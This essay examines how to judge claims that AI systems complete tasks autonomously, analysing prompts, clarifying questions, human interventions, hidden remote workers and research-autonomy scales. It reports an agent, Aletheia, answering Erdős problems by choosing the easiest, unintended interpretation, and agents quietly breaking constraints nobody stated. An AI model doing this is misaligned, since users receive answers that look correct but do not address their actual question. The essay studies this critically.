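The conjecture takes up only ten words of the problem statement. The rest defines terms and rules out misreadings, for instance by specifying that two parallel edges form a cycle and that disconnected graphs are allowed. The standard for a finished answer lists six kinds of result that are not good enough, such as a proof for special classes of graph or a reduction to another unproved conjecture. A strict criterion should allow both parts, because they explain what the user wants and leave the work to the system.

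Almost half of the message is about method. OpenAI let the model use up to 64 agents at once and explained how to manage them, much as a research director might instruct a team. The model was to start the agents on very different approaches and not tell most of them which approach was currently the favourite. It was also to keep a register of the approaches, mark a route as blocked if it depended on a lemma as hard as the original conjecture, and have adversarial agents attack every candidate proof.

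Two sentences of this advice, 60 words in all, contain some mathematics. One suggests so many kinds of approach, including flow formulations and embeddings, that it narrows the search only slightly. The other lists errors that the adversarial agents should look for, such as a closed trail that repeats an edge and so is not a cycle. This list is hard to classify. A referee would check each item in a finished proof, which makes it part of the standard, but knowing where proofs of this conjecture tend to go wrong takes expertise.

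The encouragement includes an instruction to spend "at least 8 hours" before considering giving up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the prompt is meant to get the model to put in the necessary effort. But the model took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The prompt also contains inconsistent instructions, first to return the strongest partial derivation if no proof survives, and a few lines later not to return a partial result. Measuring how much these instructions helped would require running the model without them.

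A strict criterion has reason to disallow encouragement, even though encouragement contains no information about the problem. If a system gives up unless its user tells it to persist, the user is supplying something the system lacks. Among the rules for searching the web, the ban on looking up a solution takes help away, so a strict criterion has no reason to object to it. Telling the model not to answer that the conjecture is open is more like encouragement.

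The shortest part of OpenAI's prompt may be the most important. It reads, "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists." OpenAI thus told the model which way the answer goes, and did so again by asking it to return only with an "affirmative" proof. The proof still has to stand without the assumption, but the assumption removes the need to decide how much effort to spend looking for a counterexample.

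OpenAI did not know that the conjecture was true, so the sentence telling the model to assume a proof existed was a guess and did not leak the answer. The same instruction might have failed on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's conjecture about this problem, but an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. Telling that model to assume a proof existed would have pointed it in the wrong direction.

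The sentence counts as help if the task was to find out whether the conjecture is true, because OpenAI supplied half of the answer. If the task was to prove the conjecture, the sentence is part of the task. The run is therefore good evidence that the model can prove a hard statement from one message, but weaker evidence that it can settle an open question that way.

### What a short request costs

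The strict criterion allows 218 of the 693 words. If the user sent only the ten-word conjecture, the system would have to guess whatever the user left out. For example, $\{5\}$ is a correct answer to a request for a set of whole numbers in which none divides another, but it probably isn't what the user wants.

This happened often in a large test of Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind. On December 2–9, 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, gave the agent all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. It returned 212 answers that it considered potentially correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

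| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, only 13 addressed the intended question. In the other 50, the agent had misinterpreted the problem, often in a way that made it trivial. Feng, Trinh and colleagues found that the agent tended to choose the interpretation that was easiest to answer, even when a human expert would have seen immediately that this was not the intended one.

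These numbers do not measure how often the agent could prove something new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include solutions already in the literature, and that a problem listed as "open" on the website might not be. Nine of the 13 had earlier solutions. The agent also ran on a late-2025 model that was substantially weaker than the one DeepMind had in January 2026, so the success rate is a poor guide to current systems.

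One remedy is to write the request in a formal language. Another DeepMind team restricted its agent to open Erdős problems that people had already written in formal logic, and reported in May 2026 that the agent had solved 9 of 353. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom similarly ask models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A model then cannot pass by answering a convenient misreading of the English. But a formal request is much harder to write, and an error in the translation could again let a model pass by answering the wrong question. A precisely stated task can also still be hard. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on these problems, which Bloom had chosen partly for their difficulty.

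Most work outside mathematics has no formal language for stating a task. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations, and each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable such as a report or spreadsheet. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made a second version with prompts that were on average 42% as long, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 produced worse work from the short prompts than from the originals, and the model struggled most with working out the context.

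Shortening the prompts hurt performance, but the experiment doesn't show which omission was responsible. The cuts included advice on method, which a strict criterion would exclude, and formatting expectations, which are part of the standard for a finished answer. If a system did badly only because it wasn't told the required format, that wouldn't show a lack of autonomy.

*AM-Bench* (2026), an October 2026 test of agents, separates the effects by making one kind of information at a time ambiguous or missing:

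- With an unclear goal, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask for information. (Whether an answer to such a question counts as help is a separate problem.)
- With unclear context, agents used about 66,600 more tokens, the units of text that models process, without succeeding more often. Searching for the right data sources may explain much of this.
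- With unclear constraints, agents completed nearly as many tasks, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

The last result is the most worrying for a user, because the finished work looks fine. It is also the least surprising, since an agent can hardly follow a rule that nobody has mentioned. Only the extra tokens spent on context seem to be a consequence of real autonomy, because the agents found context for themselves that the user could have provided.

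Agents that search the web and write reports have the same difficulty. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), leaving out or obscuring a single key detail lowered the agents' scores on many queries. Precise technical terms and limits on scope mattered more than the user's preferences. The stronger agents generally lost more points when the request was fully underspecified, perhaps partly because they had more to lose. Careful requests therefore still seem necessary, even with better models.

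### Context the user never types

A short message can come with a lot of other material. In GDPval, 67.7% of the tasks required at least one reference file, and one task had 38. If a manager attaches a folder of files and types "write the quarterly report", the whole folder is part of the request.

Memory can shorten a request in the same way. A passenger can say "Take me home" to a regular driver but has to give a new one the address. An assistant that remembers its user's earlier projects can also work from a few words, because the user has already supplied the other details.

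The harness can also contain standing instructions that the user never sees. In a general prompt, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5, among other things, to convert its documents to images and check them for formatting errors before submitting them. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its work this way rose from 15% to 97%, and the rate at which graders preferred its work to a human expert's rose by 5 percentage points.

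Standing instructions make it hard to judge a request by itself, because developers and users can put the same help in different places. To check proofs, for example, Aletheia has a separate component, the Verifier, that examines each solution and can send it back for revision. OpenAI put equivalent instructions in the cycle double cover prompt. Price learned to do the checking by hand, according to Quanta Magazine, by giving each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot and asking it to find mistakes. Counting only the words in the request would make Aletheia look more autonomous than GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra merely because DeepMind put its instructions somewhere else.

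### A rule for counting context

One way to deal with this is to ask two questions about each piece of information that reaches the system.

Anything the system uses to do the task counts as part of the system if it would have been there, unchanged, had the user asked for a different task of the same kind. Otherwise, it counts as part of the request, no matter who wrote it or where the system stores it.

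The user may include information in the request if a competent stranger would need it to understand what the user wants or would be unable to find it out. Information that only makes the task easier counts as help. In a similar test, GDPval had a second member of each occupation confirm that a colleague could complete the task from the context provided.

The second question assumes that one can clarify a task without doing part of it, and there is some evidence for this. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a method for making vague prompts more specific. The new prompts improved the models' performance on several question-answering tests but revealed no more of the answers than prompts that were fully specified from the start.

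The rule sorts the cases as follows:

| Case | Part of the system | Free | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price's prompt | The 36 words of framing and reminder, if Price uses them for every problem | The problem, "proof or disproof", the ban on searching | Nothing clear |
| Cycle double cover prompt | General advice on running agents, and encouragement, if OpenAI uses them for every problem | The problem and the standard | The direction of the answer, the suggested approaches, perhaps the list of errors |
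| Aletheia on the Erdős problems | The Verifier and the rest of the harness | The problem | Nothing |
| GDPval, original prompts | Tools and standing instructions | Reference files, the required format | How to approach the problem, where to find data in the files |
| GDPval, short prompts | The same | Reference files | Little or nothing |

The rule is more lenient toward the cycle double cover prompt than the strict criterion was. About 270 of the 333 words on method would apply to almost any conjecture, and so would most of the encouragement. If OpenAI moved this general text into a harness, the request would be about half as long, and the only clear help left in it would be the direction of the answer and the suggested approaches.

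Treating the instructions as part of the system would change nothing about the run, but it would require OpenAI to use the same instructions for every problem and count the failures as well. Aletheia's results are informative because the same harness attempted all 700 problems. A prompt that someone adjusted for one problem and published after it worked is much weaker evidence of what the system will do with the next one.

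Developers could also abuse the rule by defining "the same kind" of task very narrowly. A harness that contains the list of errors for cycle double covers would satisfy the rule if the kind were "proofs about cycle double covers". The developer could then claim autonomy only for that kind of task, which few people would find impressive. (Knowledge that developers build into a system raises a similar question about general intelligence.)

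It is harder to decide whether memory counts as part of the system or part of the request. Suppose a user corrects an assistant's first monthly sales report twenty times, and the assistant then writes the next one from the message "do the usual". The assistant would remember those corrections whatever the user asked for next, so the memory counts as part of the system, and the assistant now does the task from three words. That seems right for this user. But the claim is about an assistant with this history, and a new customer who sends the same message to the same product will get nothing useful. A developer who reports such a result should therefore include what the system remembered when the request arrived. If the user had instead saved a note about how to write next month's report, the note would count as part of next month's request.

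## Which human acts after the request count as help

If a passenger asks a driverless car to go to the airport and then says "Terminal 2" or grabs the wheel, either act is an intervention. Grabbing the wheel counts more against the claim that the car made the trip by itself, because a passenger who names a terminal hasn't done any of the driving.

### Six kinds of intervention

How much an intervention matters depends partly on whether the system would have failed without it, and on whether it supplies skill, meaning knowledge, judgement or ability that a competent worker in the system's place would already have.

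| What the person supplies | Example | Would the system have failed without it? | Does it pass on skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "Terminal 2" | Often | Only if the system could have found it out |
| Authority | Approving a payment, entering a password | Usually, because it would have had to stop | Only if the person checks the decision |
| Persistence | "Try again" | Sometimes | Only if it reveals that the last answer was wrong |
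| Selection | Picking the best of ten proofs | Depends on how often a single run succeeds | Yes, if the person can recognise a good one |
| Correction | "You missed the exit" | Usually | Yes |
| Direct work | Taking the wheel | Usually | Yes, in place of the system's own |

An intervention clearly counts as help if the answer to both questions is yes. A car that needs its passenger's card to pay a toll would fail without it, but this doesn't make it a worse driver. A nervous passenger who grabs the wheel on an easy bend supplies skill the car didn't need. That trip shows neither that the car depends on its passenger nor that it could have taken the bend alone. To show that it could, the developer would have to repeat the trip with nobody touching the wheel.

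A stricter criterion would count any human act after the request as help. This is easier to apply, since one only has to check whether anyone did anything, but it would not distinguish a car whose passenger has to specify the airport terminal from a car that needs a driver.

When a user says "try again" after seeing an answer, the reply can reveal that the answer was wrong. Suppose a mathematician asks whether a conjecture is true, the system answers "no", and the mathematician replies "try again". If the mathematician says this only when an answer is wrong, the reply reveals that the conjecture is true. A program that sent "try again" after every answer, right or wrong, would pass on no skill. It would supply only persistence, much like the encouragement in OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt, and a developer could build it into the harness.

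Selection can contribute more than it seems to. If each run of a system independently has a probability $p$ of producing a correct proof, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs is correct is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, this is about 89%. A mathematician who can recognise a correct proof will therefore end up with one 89% of the time, compared with 20% for someone who picks a run at random. If a computer can check the proofs, as it can when they are written in Lean, the system achieves the same success rate without human help.

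Some corrections help the system more than others. If a person says only "this step is wrong", the system still has to find out why, but "this step fails when $n$ is even" also tells it which case to fix.

### Clarifying questions

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* sorts agents' responses to a request that leaves something out into three classes: asking about it, stating an assumption and carrying on, or not noticing. One of the harder questions about the criterion is whether asking makes an agent less autonomous.

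The case for counting an agent's questions as dependence is that if it waits for an answer, it can't finish when nobody is there. If a user starts a job in the evening and the agent stops overnight to ask a question, the job waits until morning. Questions can also give part of the work back to the user. An agent that asks "how should I structure the report?" is asking the user to do the planning.

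The argument for counting a clarifying question as competence is that some facts exist only in the user's head. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) describe a request to count the "quick pit stops" in a database of motor races, with no definition of "quick". However skilled an agent is, it can't work out which threshold the user has in mind. They argue that an agent that guesses correctly is merely lucky, yet most benchmarks score it the same as an agent that would have asked.

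If the user had included the threshold in the request, it would not have counted as help. It seems odd to count it because the user supplied it ten minutes later. If anything, the agent that had to ask did more of the work, because it noticed that the threshold was missing.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much answers to an agent's questions matter. They adapted 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000, and gave coding agents incomplete requests. Another AI model played the client and used the full requirements to answer questions. An agent could ask any number of questions, but then had to build the software without further contact. A task counted as complete only if the software passed every acceptance test.

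For two of the weaker models in the study, Li and colleagues compared this procedure with two others, one in which the agent could not ask anything and one in which it had the full requirements from the start:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before starting work | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

If every answer counts as help, GPT-5.6 Luna can do about 6% of these jobs by itself. That figure seems to reflect how incomplete the requests were more than how dependent the agent was. The details that agents had to ask about included how the client would run the program and what form its inputs and outputs should take. A human freelancer who wasn't allowed to ask would probably have failed most of the tests too. Li and colleagues drew the requirements partly from recorded conversations in which real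 freelancers had learned them from their clients.

The gap between 49% and 75% is better evidence of a weakness in the agent, which could have asked for everything it needed but either didn't ask or failed to use the answers. Across the nine models in the main comparison, agents got 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements wrong even after the client had fully explained them. GPT-5.6 Luna failed the remaining 25% of tasks even with full requirements, which shows a limit on its capability, not its autonomy.

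Li and colleagues instructed their agents to clarify critical details, so their experiment is weak evidence of whether an agent would ask without being told to. Trinh and colleagues tested this with 300 software and database tasks, most of which were missing three to five details that an agent could not find or guess. The agents had a tool for asking a simulated human but had to decide when to use it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but only about 39% when it had to ask for it. On the software tasks, the best model solved only about a tenth when it had to ask. These models date from early 2026. In the later study by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the jobs after asking questions, but the tasks were different and it had been instructed to ask.

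An agent could also ask about everything, which would waste the user's time. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine precision $P$, the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, with recall $R$, the share of the gaps that its questions resolve:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An agent that resolves four out of five gaps by asking fifty questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

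Two of their other results support the view that asking is a skill. Rewarding a smaller model for useful questions improved both its questions and its success rate, and training on database tasks helped it with software tasks too. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it had access to the database, but only 11% when it could read the task without opening the database, which suggests that an agent often has to do part of the job before it knows what to ask.

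But some questions do ask for help. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user knew both how the software should behave and which files needed changing. An agent can find the right files by reading the code, so a user who names them does some of the agent's work. Llama 3.1 70B obtained file locations in 30% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, did so in only 12%. Letting agents ask questions improved their results by up to 74%, and *Ambig-SWE* attributes some of the benefit in most models to file locations.

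The rule for what a request may contain also applies to answers. An answer counts as help if a competent worker would not have needed to ask for it. Telling a driver "Terminal 2" is not help, because no driver could have guessed it. Telling a programmer "the error is in this file" counts as help, because a competent programmer could have found the error alone. The user still has to be available to answer, and a developer should report that burden separately from the system's skill. An agent that states an assumption and carries on doesn't need the user to be available, but it risks doing the wrong job.

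### Approvals and passwords

A human approval can be necessary for a result without contributing any skill. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs one click before it can earn money. The person who clicks doesn't tell the agent how to earn it, so the agent may be just as capable as one that needs no approval, and about as risky.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 payments and its user approves them all. Removing the approval step would have changed nothing. If the user instead rejects ten payments because they would have gone to fraudsters, those rejections are corrections, because the user is supplying judgement that the agent lacks. A developer can therefore look at what users reject to judge whether approvals count as help, although a user who rejects nothing may have found no mistakes or may not have looked.

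Passwords also supply authority rather than skill. A user can often provide them before the work starts, which makes them part of the request, so the agent doesn't have to stop and ask. The agent would then look more autonomous on a strict count of interventions, although its abilities would be the same. Feng and colleagues point out that this would also create a security risk, because the agent would have to store the user's credentials. A strict count is probably a poor criterion, since it gives developers a reason to collect every password in advance.

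### Who did the mathematics?

Mathematicians who publish results obtained with AI often want to explain who contributed what. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose three levels, loosely modelled on the SAE levels for cars:

- **H, primarily human:** people produce the core mathematics, and AI contributes at most minor parts, such as literature searches or routine proofs.
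- **C, collaboration:** people and AI both contribute in an essential way.
- **A, essentially autonomous:** AI produces the core mathematics without any essential human intervention.

A number from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough) separately grades how significant the result is. They apply the scheme to their own work with Aletheia and a related system called Deep Think:

| Result | What people did | What AI did | Level |
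|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights, constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry | Asked three questions and wrote the paper | All of the mathematics | A2 |
| Erdős problem 1051 | Checked the solution | Solved the problem | A1 |
| A generalisation of problem 1051 | Proposed general versions and completed the proof | Solved the original and suggested a broader version | C2 |
| Inequalities for independent sets in networks | Turned an outline into a full proof, with simpler arguments | Solved an easier case, then supplied the outline and its main ideas | C2 |
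| Time bounds for an algorithm used in decision problems | Most of the paper, including a weaker bound | Improved one bound | H2 |

Feng, Trinh and colleagues use the paper on eigenweights as their main example of autonomous research. According to the card they published to document it, a person asked Aletheia for the eigenweights of one family of mathematical groups, then for those of a second family and a third. Aletheia answered all three correctly. The second and third questions came after the work began, but they contained no method or correction, so they are more like new requests than help with the first. Even if the first solution made the later ones easier, Aletheia had produced that solution itself.

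Level A allows some human involvement. Feng, Trinh and colleagues rate the Erdős solutions Level A because people only corrected minor inaccuracies. People also wrote the final versions of all the papers, on the principle that only humans can take responsibility for them. Whether the eigenweights project was end to end therefore depends on whether the task was to find a proof or to produce a paper.

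They also call the Erdős project as a whole "semi-autonomous", because mathematicians had to sort through Aletheia's answers, most of which were wrong. The individual solutions can still be rated level A, because Aletheia returned at most one answer to each problem. The mathematicians graded its answer to problem 1051 but did not choose it from several. But a user who couldn't check proofs would not have known which of the 212 answers to trust.

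The levels grade the finished result, not the system. For the paper on decision problems, Aletheia found a better bound than any of the mathematicians or other AI systems that had tried, and the paper uses Aletheia's argument. Feng, Trinh and colleagues still rate the paper level H because the bound is a small part of it. If the task was to improve the bound, Aletheia may have done all of it. A paper's H rating therefore doesn't show that the AI needed much help with its own part.

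#### OpenAI's First Proof submissions

First Proof is a test in which eleven mathematicians published ten small theorems from their own unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten "with limited human supervision". OpenAI believes at least five of the proofs are probably correct. It initially thought a sixth was too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

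Staff intervened in four ways:

- They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. This is more than encouragement, because someone had to judge which strategies looked fruitful.
- For some attempts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after hearing from experts. OpenAI says that this was to make the reasoning easier to verify. But if an expert can't follow a step, the step may have a gap, and a request to explain it tells the model where to look.
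- They passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. A harness could do this, so it probably contributed little skill.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. This is selection of the kind that can turn an unreliable system into a much more reliable one.

The submissions seem to fall between C and A, and the right level may differ by problem. A proof that the model found in one run and staff only formatted would be an A, while one that depended on a mathematician noticing a promising idea in a failed attempt would be closer to a C. OpenAI added an appendix of prompts and examples that "aim to simulate" what staff typed but are not a complete record. Feng, Trinh and colleagues suggest a higher standard for results at levels C and A, which is to publish at least the most important original prompts and outputs.

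The model was also still in training. James R. Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, says it solved two problems when he tried it over a weekend, and more as training continued. It solved problem 6 and then, two days later, problem 4. Several versions of the model therefore produced the five proofs, and staff decided when to try each version.

Google entered Aletheia in the same test and claimed "absolutely no human intervention". Aletheia apparently solved six problems, though experts disagreed about one of them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. If Google's claim is right, its six proofs are stronger evidence of autonomy than OpenAI's five, by more than the one-problem difference suggests. Undisclosed human input is one possible reason the companies did so much better than the public, according to the same article. In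 the second round, First Proof's own team has to be able to run the models.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found in collaboration with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all four machine checks of it finished without errors.

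*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's statement about how the work was divided. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a toy setting, a simpler problem that resembles the real one. "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", Alpöge writes, and from then on Claude took over more of the work and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

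An older proof of a related theorem relies on a property called multiplicity, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of constructions known as theta lifts. One of Claude's contributions was to suggest a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$ for a sum over the numbers up to $X$. Alpöge expects this single line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

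On DeepMind's scale, the proof would be a C4, a landmark result to which a person and an AI both made essential contributions. Alpöge's guidance went beyond encouragement and approval to include choosing the ideas to combine and finding the setting in which they might work. These are among the most skilled parts of mathematical research.

It is much less clear whether Claude would have failed without the help. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced. Claude might have combined the same ideas if someone had simply asked it to prove the hypothesis, or it might have failed. Level C means that a person helped, whether or not the system needed it. Liam Price's proof about primitive sets is a far smaller result, but it is better evidence of autonomy because Price asked once and gave no method.

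### Help the user never sees

A robotaxi passenger may do nothing during a trip while someone else helps the car. In March 2026, Senator Ed Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the remote workers who assist self-driving vehicles and accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency", according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

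Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that when a car is uncertain about a situation, it sends the company's remote staff a specific request for information, and a worker replies with advice that the car can use or reject. The company says these staff don't watch the cars continuously. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that one group of workers, the Event Response Team, can move a stopped vehicle.

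In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these workers on duty at any given time, for 3,000 cars that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the workers were never idle, that is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, so they can't be doing most of the driving. But two minutes is long enough for several short questions, so most rides could still need help.

Some of this advice counts as help under the rule for clarifying questions. A competent driver in the car could usually see which lane is open, so a worker who tells the car this is supplying judgement the car lacks. News of a closure two miles ahead, which no driver could see, is more like a traffic report.

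The companies emphasise that their vehicles stay safe even if no remote worker answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that if nobody responds, an Aurora driverless truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. SAE level 4 requires this. But a truck that pulls over has not delivered its load, so a vehicle can reach level 4 and still depend on remote workers to finish some of its trips.

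May Mobility, another company, said in a reply published with Interiano's that its remote staff can suggest or approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. These approvals seem to require more judgement than a click to release a payment, since the worker has to decide whether an unusual manoeuvre is a good idea. Neither company told Markey how often its vehicles send requests for assistance, the figure most needed to judge their autonomy.

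A remote worker is only an adviser if the vehicle can reject bad advice and so makes the decision itself. Otherwise, the advice works more like a command. Every company told Senator Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

Some companies have used hidden workers for much more than advice. US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, former chief executive of the online shopping company Nate, with fraud over claims about the company's AI, because people alledgedly did the supposedly automated work by hand. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

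Presto Automation sold a voice system, Presto Voice, that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) announced settled charges that the company had misled investors about it. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order taking, but workers it had hired, mainly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of orders placed through the version that used Presto's own technology. The SEC found that people had to enter every order in the first version and about 70% of orders in a later pilot version (quoted in Cooley PubCo, 2025). Presto agreed to a cease-and-desist order but paid no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary.

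Presto had also reported that its system completed a very high proportion of orders "without human intervention". The SEC found that this meant without intervention by restaurant staff. The claim would have looked true to a restaurant manager, because nobody behind the counter had to take the order. Under a literal reading of Molina's definition, Presto Voice could have counted as autonomous even when a worker overseas typed in the whole order.

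## Where a whole task begins and ends

Presto's claim was misleading because workers entered orders that the system had supposedly taken by itself. A developer can also make a system look fully autonomous without hiding any workers, by defining the task to exclude what people did. For example, a driverless car does the whole trip to the airport only if unloading the luggage isn't part of the trip.

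A request for a short errand usually makes clear where the errand ends, but larger tasks have less obvious boundaries. Scientific research, for example, has no agreed starting point and no obvious end, yet developers already claim that AI can do it end to end.

### The steps of research

King's survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (August 2026) describes research as a loop. A scientist starts with existing knowledge, asks a question, forms hypotheses, runs experiments, and uses the observations to revise that knowledge. The revised knowledge raises new questions, so the loop has no last step. Anyone who claims that a system does the whole loop therefore has to choose a stopping point, such as an experimental result, a finished paper, or a finding that other scientists have repeated and can build on.

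King grades systems on six levels, according to how much people intervene in this process:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the calculations and searches that people ask for | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | One bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2 | Several linked tasks, perhaps including proposing hypotheses | Select, approve and pass on information repeatedly |
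| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments, then updates its model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports conclusions within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Finds important problems, invents concepts and methods, and runs long programmes of research | Nothing in the discovery process |

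Reporting the conclusions first appears in the description at level 4, so a level 3 system could run every experiment and leave someone else to write the paper. King also separates autonomy from how well a system performs, how often it makes mistakes and how much its discoveries matter. A level 3 system might discover something important while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

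The robot Adam, which King and colleagues built to study yeast genetics, seems to fit level 3. Adam held several competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots, and revised each hypothesis's probability. King credits Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles.

King also writes that any break in the loop turns a system back into a tool. This seems too strict, because people chose Adam's narrow field of study, and that choice is arguably a break between knowledge and questions. The levels are more informative because they show where people are involved.

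### Choosing the question

Some scales reserve their top level for systems that form objectives as well as carry them out. *ZGCM-1* (Jiyan He, Guang Liang and colleagues, 2026), a report on building a language model with the help of AI agents, uses a scale from 1 to 5. At level 4, AI plans, carries out and revises its work within objectives that people have set. At level 5, it also identifies the objectives. King splits this change across two levels, where AI identifies subsidiary questions at level 4 and important new problems at level 5.

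Even at the highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, the researcher still supplies the idea and outlines the plan. At level 3, the researcher decides what to do next and a coding agent works out how. At level 4, the highest, the agent runs one experiment after another for hours or days without waiting for instructions (the longest reported session lasted over 20 hours).

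Under the end-to-end criterion, the user sets the top-level goal, so a system can do a whole task without forming its own objectives. However, a broad request can make choosing some objectives part of the task. "Find out whether this gene makes this enzyme" specifies the question, but with "find out something new about yeast", the system has to do most of the choosing. If a system can only handle the first request, its developer could truthfully say that it answers such questions end to end, but not that it does biology end to end.

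### Different levels within one project

The ZGCM-1 team applied its scale to its own work. Nine core contributors each rated how much responsibility AI agents could take on in 11 types of task, which gave 99 ratings. The team then agreed on a level for each type:

| Level | What it means | Types of task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | AI works independently within objectives that people set | Running and monitoring experiments; deploying the model |
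| 3 | AI adapts routine work, but people approve decisions with large consequences | Cleaning, acquiring and generating data; writing low-level operators; designing training software; managing the computing cluster; evaluating the model |
| 2 | AI follows procedures that people specify | Designing the model's architecture; designing its learning algorithms |

The agents could launch training runs, use the logs to work out why a run had failed, and adjust the settings. In one case they made training substantially faster by changing how data moved from storage. People still had to direct the design of the model.

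The team concludes that giving each type of task its own level makes more sense than giving the whole workflow one. A single level for "building a language model" would arguably have to be 2, because the project cannot finish without the parts that depend most on people.

These levels are the opinions of people who built the model, and the team says they are not standardised measurements. The contributors disagreed, sometimes sharply. Seven put model evaluation at level 4, one at level 3 and one at level 1, and the team settled on level 3.

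Part of this disagreement may be about where evaluation begins. The team's own diagnostic test runs in two or three minutes without human help. But researchers decided what the test should measure, settled disagreements about scoring and approved changes to the questions. A contributor who counted only running the test as evaluation would naturally rate it higher than one who also counted designing it.

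### An AI-written paper in peer review

Feng and colleagues gave The AI Scientist as an example of a system at their highest level of autonomy. Its developer, Sakana AI, developed a second version with university researchers and submitted three papers that version generated to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes the papers as "entirely generated end-to-end by AI".

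Within a single run, this description is accurate. The system refined a hypothesis, wrote and ran the code for its experiments, analysed the data, drew the figures and wrote every word of the paper. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text. But Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, the technical report on the project, describe several things that people did around the runs:

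| Stage | What the system did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Nothing | Supplied the workshop's theme |
| Ideas | Proposed about 20, then about 20 more | Changed the instructions between the two batches to get more applied ideas, then chose 3 of the roughly 40 |
| Papers | Wrote several complete papers for each idea | Chose the best paper for each idea |
| After submission | Nothing | Reviewed the papers and code, and withdrew the successful paper |

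In its announcement, Sakana AI mentions supplying the topic and choosing the papers, but not choosing the ideas.

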